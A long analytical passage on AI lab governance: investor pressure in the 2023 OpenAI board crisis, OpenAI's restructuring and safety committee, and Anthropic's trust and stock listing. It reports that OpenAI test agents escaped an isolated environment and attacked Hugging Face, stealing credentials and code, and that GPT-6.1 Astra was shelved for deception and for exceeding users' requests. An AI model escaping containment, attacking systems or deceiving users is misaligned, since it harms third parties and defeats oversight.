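Most witnesses had a financial or personal interest in how people understood these events. Nadella was defending a company that Musk was suing, and Altman was a defendant. Sutskever testified that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion, according to CTech, and Brockman's were worth around $30 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Murati now runs a competing start-up. Toner and McCauley were explaining a decision after which they lost their seats. Musk's lawyers selected the exhibits that GeekWire examined, so documents that helped OpenAI or Microsoft may be missing.

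Testimony of this kind is most useful when it damages the person giving it or when opponents agree. For example, Toner and Nadella both described Microsoft's offer and the staff's threat to leave. Messages from the time are better evidence than explanations of motive given two and a half years later, though people also choose their words carefully in messages. No witness can establish what the directors would have done if Microsoft had made no offer. We also can't tell from one crisis how often investors get their way at other labs.

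### Investor pressure

The directors appointed Shear after a full weekend of lobbying by investors, so lobbying alone was not enough to sway them. They gave way after Microsoft's offer, which made it much easier for employees to carry out their threat to leave. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. In Toner's account, it made the threat more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand reinstatement.

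The offer may also have changed what the collapse of OpenAI would achieve. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. He recalled Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit board could reasonably think so if closing the company would slow dangerous work, but the argument is much weaker if the same researchers would continue at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing them.

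Toner testified that the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic and making Amodei the head of OpenAI. In 2019 OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors received nothing. But Microsoft had approval rights over mergers, so it could probably have blocked this one.

Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. He testified that employees were about to leave in large numbers and that he did not want competitors to hire them. He said hiring them at Microsoft was "definitely not my preferred thing". Murati's messages support part of this account, since they show people inside OpenAI asking for Microsoft's help. Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* quotes her telling Altman she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". But Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees would have put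 the same pressure on the board even if Nadella made it only to protect Microsoft's investment.

The messages about new directors are the clearest evidence that an investor helped choose who would oversee the lab. Altman asked whether particular candidates were acceptable, and GeekWire published an unredacted version of the thread during the trial that identifies most of them. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, and testified that his reason was their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella suggested, joined in March 2024.

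GeekWire calls Microsoft's influence over the choice of new directors a "shadow veto", which slightly overstates it. Summers joined the board even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called him "too risky". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. The outgoing directors did technically appoint their successors, as Taylor testified, but they did so under threat of losing almost the entire staff, while Altman was checking the names with Microsoft, which had offered to hire those employees.

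Microsoft's preferences for OpenAI's new board had some bearing on safety. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in AI safety, Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors with enough maturity to keep OpenAI from collapsing. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team preparing for the risks of very advanced AI, testified that she was worried because the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. OpenAI told Campbell in late 2024 that it would dissolve her team. In the reported testimony, she did not link that decision to Microsoft, and a board with no input from investors might have made the same decision.

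### Employee equity

Employees had their own financial reasons to want Altman back. If he returned, they could probably sell shares in Thrive's tender offer, and if he did not, Microsoft had offered to match what they would lose by leaving. $25 billion divided among the roughly 750 people who eventually signed the letter is about $33 million each. Staying at OpenAI under Shear was financially the worst choice, since the tender offer was in doubt and colleagues were leaving.

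Staff pressure is difficult to treat as an alternative to investor pressure. Thrive was offering to buy the employees' shares, and Microsoft was offering to replace those shares. Neither company had to instruct the staff, because both offers already gave employees a financial reason to insist on Altman's return or leave with him.

The testimony provides little evidence of how much money influenced employees. Sutskever denied being concerned about his equity that weekend, and his lawyer would not let him put a value on it. He said he changed sides because he feared OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. At the trial, he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra. Murati gave a similar reason. She testified that Altman had been deceptive and had created chaos, but also that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former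 technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Some employees were clearly motivated by more than money. Pachocki and other researchers had resigned by Friday night, before Microsoft had made any offers. The hundreds who signed the open letter on Monday took a much smaller risk, so their signatures are weaker evidence of loyalty to Altman.

### The board's own handling

The strongest evidence against the directors comes from two people who voted with the majority. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he had not checked several of the claims with the people they concerned. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Toner acknowledged that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side and had not looked at their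 personnel files.

Nadella called the board's conduct "amateur city" and testified that he never got a specific explanation for Altman's firing. Employees deciding whether to follow Altman also could not judge whether the board was right, because its public statement accused him of a lack of candour but gave no examples. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification even though she had supplied much of the evidence.

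Toner blamed Murati for part of this. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati had been "remarkably passive" and had not told employees that her complaints had helped persuade the board. Toner said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" without realising that "she was the wind". If Murati had defended the decision from the start, more employees might have waited to hear the reasons.

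Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". A slower process might have been fairer, but it would have given Altman time to organise support. The directors could have prepared evidence to publish immediately after the firing without losing surprise. Sutskever's and Toner's evidence mostly concerns poor preparation, which can also happen at a board that shareholders elect, although the crisis has become a warning about boards that answer to nobody.

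The board's mistakes and Microsoft's money probably reinforced each other. Microsoft's offer would have mattered much less if the directors had kept the staff's confidence. Without the offer, angry employees would have had to find jobs separately and give up valuable shares, and some would probably have stayed.

### Was the firing about safety?

Investors helped to overturn the board's firing of Altman, but how much this reveals about their influence on safety depends on why the directors fired him. The directors may have been trying to prevent a dangerous release, which would make the firing a safety decision, or they may simply have lost patience with his management, which would make it an ordinary personnel decision.

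In December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate why the previous board had fired Sam Altman. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the directors fired Altman because trust between them had broken down. The firm ruled out concerns about unsafe or insecure products, the speed of OpenAI's work, its financial position and what it had told investors, customers or business partners. WilmerHale found that the previous board had acted within its authority and had described its reasons accurately, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

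OpenAI did not publish the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached these conclusions. WilmerHale's client was a committee of the board that had replaced the directors under review. In the messages asking Microsoft to accept that new board, Altman had also proposed that Taylor handle the investigation.

Some of the later testimony supports the review. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), former directors testified that they removed Altman because of concerns about his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight.

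Other testimony suggests that safety mattered to at least some of the directors. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Sutskever repeated on the stand that Altman's conduct did not help anyone build AGI safely, Republic World reported. McCauley described growing doubts about the board's ability to oversee the company just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Murati texted Altman during the crisis that the directors did not want his "hand on agi".

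The most specific safety allegation is also poorly supported. Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had wrongly told colleagues that it did not need one. Sutskever's memo covered the dispute, but he admitted in his deposition that he had heard about it from Murati and did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

The two accounts are compatible if the directors were worried more about oversight than about any one product. They relied on Altman to tell them what OpenAI was building and how it had tested it, and they no longer believed him. WilmerHale did not include dishonesty towards the board among the reasons it ruled out. On that reading, Microsoft and the other investors helped restore a chief executive whom the directors no longer trusted to inform their safety decisions, but did not force OpenAI to release a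 model that its board wanted to stop.

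## Funding that depended on OpenAI becoming a for-profit company

Eleven months after Altman's return, OpenAI took money from investors who could ask for it back if the company did not change its structure. A larger round in 2025 came with a similar condition. Investors had relied on lobbying and a job offer to influence OpenAI in 2023, but these later deals gave them a contractual right to penalise it if it did not restructure. The October 2025 restructuring removed the limits on investors' profits, but the nonprofit kept its power over directors, and its safety committee can still halt the release of a model.

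### How much money depended on the conversion

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. According to ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*, some investors could renegotiate or take back their money if OpenAI did not complete specific changes within two years. Computing's *OpenAI's record funding round comes with strings attached*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes a right to withdraw if OpenAI failed to become fully for-profit. The reports differ on how many investors had this right and what OpenAI had to do to satisfy them, so $6.6 billion is the most OpenAI might have had to return, before interest. Thrive also got an option to invest another $1 billion at the same valuation, depending on OpenAI's revenue.

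SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, led OpenAI's 2025 funding round, which was for up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Part of the money would lapse if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. According to COINTURK FINANCE, a website that summarised press reports, that part was half of the pledged investment, or $10 billion to $20 billion depending on the source. The lower figure is probably the cut to SoftBank's own commitment, which would reportedly have fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the higher figure is probably half of the whole round.

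| Date | Already paid, but reclaimable | Promised, but could lapse | Total at risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Up to $6.6bn | None | Up to $6.6bn |
| April 2025 | Up to $6.6bn | $10bn to $20bn | Up to $16.6bn to $26.6bn |
| After the restructuring of October 2025 | None | None | None |

OpenAI would probably have spent the $6.6 billion well before October 2026. It would then have had to raise new money to repay it, possibly from investors with the same objection to its structure. Losing part of the SoftBank round would have left OpenAI with less money for computing, but would not have put it in debt. Although even $26.6 billion was less than a tenth of OpenAI's $300 billion valuation, the company needed cash to pay its suppliers.

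### What Microsoft received

OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement, because Microsoft had a right to approve changes to OpenAI's structure. Microsoft had claims on OpenAI's profits and technology that OpenAI could not turn into ordinary shares on its own. SoftBank's deadline put more pressure on OpenAI than on Microsoft, although Microsoft would also have suffered if OpenAI had run short of money.

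Under the agreement the two companies announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake they valued at roughly $135 billion. Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, so OpenAI could buy more easily from other suppliers.

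Microsoft's stake was valued at $135 billion, about ten times the $13 billion it had invested. Its capped return would have grown from $92 billion to about $110 billion by then, so keeping the cap could have cost Microsoft tens of billions of dollars. The comparison is rough, because the valuation was already based on the assumption that the caps would be removed.

### From the first plan to the settlement

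OpenAI published its first plan in December 2024. The for-profit company would become a PBC with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for a stake, and would run charitable projects. OpenAI explained that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (Fortune, 2024).

Critics first argued about how much the nonprofit should receive. A charity cannot simply give away valuable assets, so the new company had to compensate the nonprofit for what it would lose. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* cites reports that the nonprofit would get a stake worth about $37.5 billion, roughly a quarter of OpenAI's valuation at the time. Experts feared this was too little.

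In April 2025, an open letter called "Not for Private Gain" raised the more basic objection that no payment could replace the nonprofit's control over how OpenAI developed AGI. The signers included former OpenAI employees, legal scholars, AI researchers and Oliver Hart, the economist who, with Zingales, had argued that companies should pursue more than market value. The letter asked the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, to intervene. Both oversee charities in their states, and either could have gone to court to block the plan.

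The end-of-2025 deadline for SoftBank's conditional money gave leverage over OpenAI to the attorneys general as well as to SoftBank. Even if OpenAI had eventually won a lawsuit, the case might have lasted past the deadline, and OpenAI would then have lost the money.

On 5 May 2025, after discussions with both offices, Taylor announced that the nonprofit would keep control. But ten days later, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that the company "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations, and that many of the arguments in a petition against it would "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

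The attorneys general agreed in October not to object to the revised plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by campaigners who had opposed the original plan, identifies 20 concessions. It describes the outcome as "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

### Who gained and who lost

Investors gained the most from the end of the profit caps, since there is no longer a limit on what they can earn from OpenAI's success. This matters most if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, which is also when its AI is likely to be most powerful. A delay at that point would now lose investors money, whereas under the caps they would have had little financial reason to oppose it.

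The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company and a warrant that could bring it more shares. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns for its owners. If that amount is V and all the caps total C, the nonprofit would have received V − C under the old structure, or nothing if V was below C. It now receives 0.26V, leaving aside the warrant and any dilution from new shares. The old structure would therefore have given it more only if V exceeded C/0.74, or about 1.35 times C.

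OpenAI has not published C, but suppose it was $1 trillion. If OpenAI earned its owners $1 trillion, the foundation would get $260 billion under the new arrangement and nothing under the old one. If it earned them $5 trillion, the foundation would get $1.3 trillion under the new arrangement, compared with $4 trillion under the old one. The foundation gave up most of its gains from extreme success for a better return in more ordinary cases. It can also sell or borrow against its shares now, whereas it might have had to wait decades for profits above the caps.

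The foundation's power over directors changed much less. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed on 27 October, only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. OpenAI needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or issue other shares with a vote on directors. SoftBank and Microsoft therefore cannot elect anyone to the board, despite their large stakes. However, the foundation can choose to give up the special shares that carry these powers. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken the powers, but the memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto.

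### Did investors force the change?

The funding terms support the view that investors forced OpenAI to restructure. By April 2025, refusing could have cost OpenAI more than $16 billion, and the company gave investors' demands as a reason for the change. Fortune noted that the caps and the unusual structure might have put off earlier investors. A nonprofit board that wanted to keep the caps would have had to explain how else OpenAI would pay for its computing.

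But OpenAI's managers also had their own reasons to want the change. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), said that nonprofit status had made it hard to pay employees in equity as well as to raise capital, and that the restructuring should make a stock market listing possible. The first plan would also have freed Altman from a nonprofit board that could fire him, as the previous board had done.

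A manager who wants to restructure a company can benefit from agreeing to a deadline, because the manager can then tell reluctant directors and regulators that the company will lose billions if they refuse. This is true even if the manager would have pursued the restructuring anyway. COINTURK FINANCE reports that OpenAI told investors in autumn 2024 that failing to restructure within two years would trigger a return of their capital. This is weak evidence of who proposed the condition, since companies normally explain a deal's terms to investors regardless of who proposed them.

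OpenAI's first plan would have removed both the caps on investors' profits and the nonprofit's control, but the final version removed only the caps. SoftBank invested anyway, and owned about 11% of OpenAI by March 2026. Investors were evidently willing to accept a nonprofit that appointed every director, provided their profits were unlimited. They probably did force the end of the caps, or at least made keeping them very expensive. The attempt to end nonprofit control looks more like something managers wanted, or an opening position that both sides were willing to abandon.

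SoftBank might still have preferred the first plan and accepted the second because the attorneys general left it no better choice. It may also have expected the nonprofit to use its control rarely, since nearly all of the nonprofit's directors would also sit on the company's board. Early drafts of the funding agreements could show who asked for which terms, but OpenAI and its investors have not published them.

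### The safety terms

Under the California memorandum, the company's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues". They may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest", so OpenAI's directors can't count lost revenue as a reason to release a dangerous model.

The rule has gaps. The memorandum does not define a safety or security issue, so directors could treat a launch date or a computing budget as a commercial matter. OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is also broad enough that a director could sincerely argue it requires staying ahead of less careful rivals, which requires revenue. Finally, the rule covers directors and safety committee members, but Altman or someone he chooses normally makes the release decision as an executive.

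The second protection is the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation. It can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must also sign a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, is not allowed to be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

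Most of this authority predates the settlement. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body of the board under Kolter, and the memorandum refers to powers that the board granted the committee that September. The settlement made these powers harder to remove, because OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's consent and either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. But the foundation can apparently change the committee's authority after giving notice, and the memorandum does not let the public or OpenAI's staff enforce its terms.

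### How the committee has used its powers

Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted when it used its authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), which checked OpenAI's compliance with the settlement, welcomes this but notes that the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, when or why. The requests may have come before the restructuring, when the committee already had similar powers. Kolter also had an interest in describing the committee as effective.

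In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents found a way onto the internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

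There had been earlier signs of trouble. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about these events.

The authority to halt a release could not have prevented this attack, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. The committee also oversees safety during development, but it could have intervened only if its members knew about the test. They are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that they had dedicated staff. The campaigners list OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of incidents like this one. That goes beyond the evidence, since the failures could have come from carelessness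 without any director putting profit first. There is also no evidence that investors asked OpenAI to keep testing.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

With OpenAI's next major model, Astra, a bad release decision could do more harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that the model was the company's first to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with additional safeguards.

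OpenAI planned to release an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the launch on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

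OpenAI's executives probably made the decision. The company's policy for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, leaves such choices to its leadership and gives Kolter's committee oversight of them. Jain is an executive, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) describes the choice as OpenAI's own. The public explanation doesn't show whether the committee asked for the delay, approved it or only heard about it afterwards, so the delay can't be counted as a use of the committee's power to halt a release.

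The committee could still have influenced the decision without issuing an order, because executives who expect a veto may withdraw a model first. Such influence is plausible because Kolter testified that the committee often slowed releases by asking questions.

The timing suggests that OpenAI was willing to accept some financial risk. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), the company was seeking $30 billion that September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Cancelling a launch could have worried those investors, but releasing a deceptive model two months after the Hugging Face attack could have worried them more, as well as customers and regulators. Shelving the model shows that OpenAI's executives will sometimes delay a release, but not what they or the committee would do if a delay clearly cost investors a lot of money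 and had no commercial benefit.

### Christiano's appointment and the planned listing

The settlement gave the foundation until October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, who did not also sit on the company's board. In September, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback and left OpenAI in 2021. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Christiano can observe the company's board meetings but not vote.

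The appointment meets the condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), which requires two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's wording is less clear. It requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, though California's attorney general may well read it more loosely.

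Christiano also joined the safety committee, and he is unusually worried about AI risk for a director of an AI lab. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimates a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down if necessary. Investors cannot remove him because they have no vote over the foundation's board, but he is only one member of the committee. He asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results" and not to treat his appointment as an endorsement.

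OpenAI may soon have many more shareholders. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By November, Brockman was saying that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI now planned to list in the first half of 2027.

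OpenAI still needs private money in the meantime. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI cut its target to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that the company had raised about $11 billion by early December and that its operating losses were nearly 24 times Anthropic's. Losses on that scale are a simpler explanation for the weak interest than the shelved model, though the model might have discouraged some investors.

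The investors of 2024 and 2025 can no longer use a conversion deadline to pressure OpenAI. New investors could make other demands, such as shares with the right to vote on directors. The foundation would have to approve those shares and could refuse, but in September 2026 all its directors except Kolter and Christiano also sat on the board of the company that would receive the money. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's powers and the committee's contract will remain in force after a stock market listing.

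## Anthropic's trust, founder votes and stock market listing

OpenAI does not yet know whether its foundation can keep its powers after a stock market listing. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 with a trust that elects most of its directors and a special share that normally lets its founders elect the rest. Under its charter and prospectus, outside investors have less formal control than they had while the company was private. These documents are much less clear about who can stop the release of a dangerous model.

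### Who elects the directors

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, elects and removes four of the directors. Shareholders elect the other three, but a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes in those elections and on almost everything else shareholders decide. Lichtenberg notes that issuing new stock can't dilute that share's voting power.

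| Share class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | The founders' company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
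| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total, according to the Associated Press. At that price the company was worth $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund that Anthropic set up hold roughly 6 billion non-voting shares. The buyers in the offering got about 5% of the company and 4% of the general votes. Anthropic warned them in the prospectus that their votes would normally make no difference to any shareholder decision or board election.

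Investors had more power before the listing. The blogger loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that holders of preferred shares, the kind that venture funds usually buy, elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. Earlier versions of the charter required either Razavi or 61% of the directors (five of the seven) to approve certain decisions. A confidential agreement listed those decisions, so outsiders don't know whether any concerned safety. Anthropic dropped this rule in September 2026, although Razavi's objection to some new share issues could still trigger protections for existing investors. Since the listing, the founders have had a majority of the votes for all three shareholder seats.

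### When the founders disagree

The founders decide by majority how to vote their special share. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. For example, if 60% of Class A votes went to one candidate for director, 60% of the founders' votes would too, and that candidate would win. Outside shareholders could therefore decide an election most easily if the founders seriously disagreed, though only for three of the seven seats.

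The founders would still have some influence in a deadlock. Their own Class A shares, about 240 million each, amount to roughly 14% of that class. Rijo found in the contracts Anthropic filed that Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, which gave him proxies they cannot revoke.

The special share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If exactly three remain, two of them can direct 50.1% of the votes. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say, so those two might own very little of Anthropic by then.

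A founder who keeps their votes but gives away most of their stock loses less money from delaying a model, so they have less financial reason to oppose a delay. But they also lose less if the company causes an accident that ruins it, so they have less financial reason to prevent one.

Outside shareholders would gain influence slowly after the special share disappeared. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board would then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. The trust would keep electing its four directors, because its share has no expiry date.

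### The trustees and the employee vote

Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, who had no financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so neither shareholders nor executives formally choose them. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' early involvement could help preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

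Shortly before the listing, the trust had four trustees and one empty seat. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. In July 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

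Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four trustees made their career in AI safety research. One of the first trustees, Paul Christiano, did, and he now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. The trustees' main task is to pick directors, and judging people may matter more for that than understanding AI models. But without much technical expertise, the trustees have to rely on others, including Anthropic's own staff, to learn whether those directors are handling safety well.

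Employees can also check the trust. The board's nominating committee can send certain trust decisions to a vote of employees, who hold Class E shares for such purposes. Rijo reports that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor. When the plan became public, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' role as casting tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues.

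The co-founders cannot vote in an employee ballot, but they can influence whether one takes place. Co-founder Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair, sits on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust. Nasdaq normally requires this committee to consist of independent directors, but Amodei can serve because the trust's power over most of the board exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company".

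Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They can do so only on decisions that can go to a staff vote, but the final say on those rests with people who own a good deal of Anthropic stock. In the OpenAI crisis, nearly all of the company's staff sided with their chief executive against directors who had no financial stake, even though the staff had no formal vote. Anthropic's employees might do the same, and they would have a vote as well as the threat of leaving. But they might also know more than the trustees about a model's dangers, so a staff vote could correct a bad decision by the trust as well as block a good one.

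### Removing the trust

Lawyers who helped design the trust described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance". Anthropic wanted to be able to undo the experiment, and announced in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. Some legal scholars call this kind of supermajority removal clause a kill switch.

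*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an entry in Longterm Wiki, an online reference that uses a language model to check its entries, lists 75% of votes as one threshold for removal before November 2025, under certain conditions. A 2026 press report put the threshold at 85%, which fits Anthropic's plan to make removal harder over time.

The company's charter is stricter. loops read the September 2026 version and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock would require the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. loops inferred that the removal clause must be in the trust agreement, which was still confidential. Anthropic filed that agreement alongside its prospectus on 26 October.

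Suppose that the 85% threshold still applies and that the founders' special share counts towards it. If all the founders' votes from that share support removal, and a fraction x of Class A votes does too, removal succeeds when:

50.1 + 49.9x ≥ 85

This gives x ≥ 0.699, so the founders need about 70% of the Class A votes. Outside shareholders cannot remove the trust on their own, because all the Class A votes together come to only 49.9%.

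The founders' own Class A shares make this slightly easier for them, because they carry about 7% of all votes and bring the founders to roughly 57%. The founders would then need another 28 percentage points, or about 65% of the other shareholders' votes. Opponents could block them with just over 15% of all votes, which is about 30% of the Class A shares, worth roughly $300 billion at the offer price. If the rule counts all votes and not only those cast, not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the trust, and small shareholders often don't vote.

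The agreement might instead exclude the special share from the count. Removal would then need 85% of Class A votes. The founders hold about 14% of Class A votes, so removal without their support would need nearly 99% of the rest. In practice, outside investors would need the founders' support under either rule.

Investors would also gain little from removing the trust while the founders' share exists. The trust's four seats would presumably pass to a general shareholder vote, in which the founders have 50.1%. Few investors would want to exchange independent trustees for more founder control unless they expected the founders to be more commercial than the trust. The removal clause is therefore more useful to founders in a dispute with the trustees than to investors who want faster releases. Even then, the founders would have to persuade most of the outside shareholders to give them the whole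 board.

If the trust lost its share, the company would remain a public benefit corporation. KSL reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, even if someone with no commitment to the mission obtained the share. But that duty leaves directors wide discretion, so it is a weak substitute for independent people who can replace them.

### What the prospectus told buyers

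Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that it has a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" and that its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against other interests. Inside, it warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anyone who read the prospectus should have understood that Anthropic might make choices that cost shareholders money.

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, takes it to mean that Anthropic does not fully maximise its profits. But he argues that it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It mentions existential risk only briefly, and he thinks it is written to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic to treat the danger more seriously, so he may be a demanding reader. Still, a company about to sell shares has a reason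 to reassure buyers that safety will not cost them much.

Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic commits unconditionally to only one part of "Pacing the Frontier", its proposal to slow the development of AI. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it will carry out the rest only if the whole industry does. That condition matches the race models, in which one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. It also means that shareholders would seldom have to pay for a long delay that Anthropic's rivals did not share.

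Rijo reports that the amended prospectus of 2 November added a more specific warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will adopt as its models become more capable. This means that Anthropic's models might soon speed up its own research enough to trigger extra safety rules.

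Mowshowitz reads this acceleration as also being the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company intends to use AI to build better AI, and says it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The ability that is supposed to make shareholders rich therefore also triggers stricter safeguards. If those safeguards prove slow or expensive, Anthropic will have to choose between following its policy and weakening it, and it has told investors that falling behind would be very costly.

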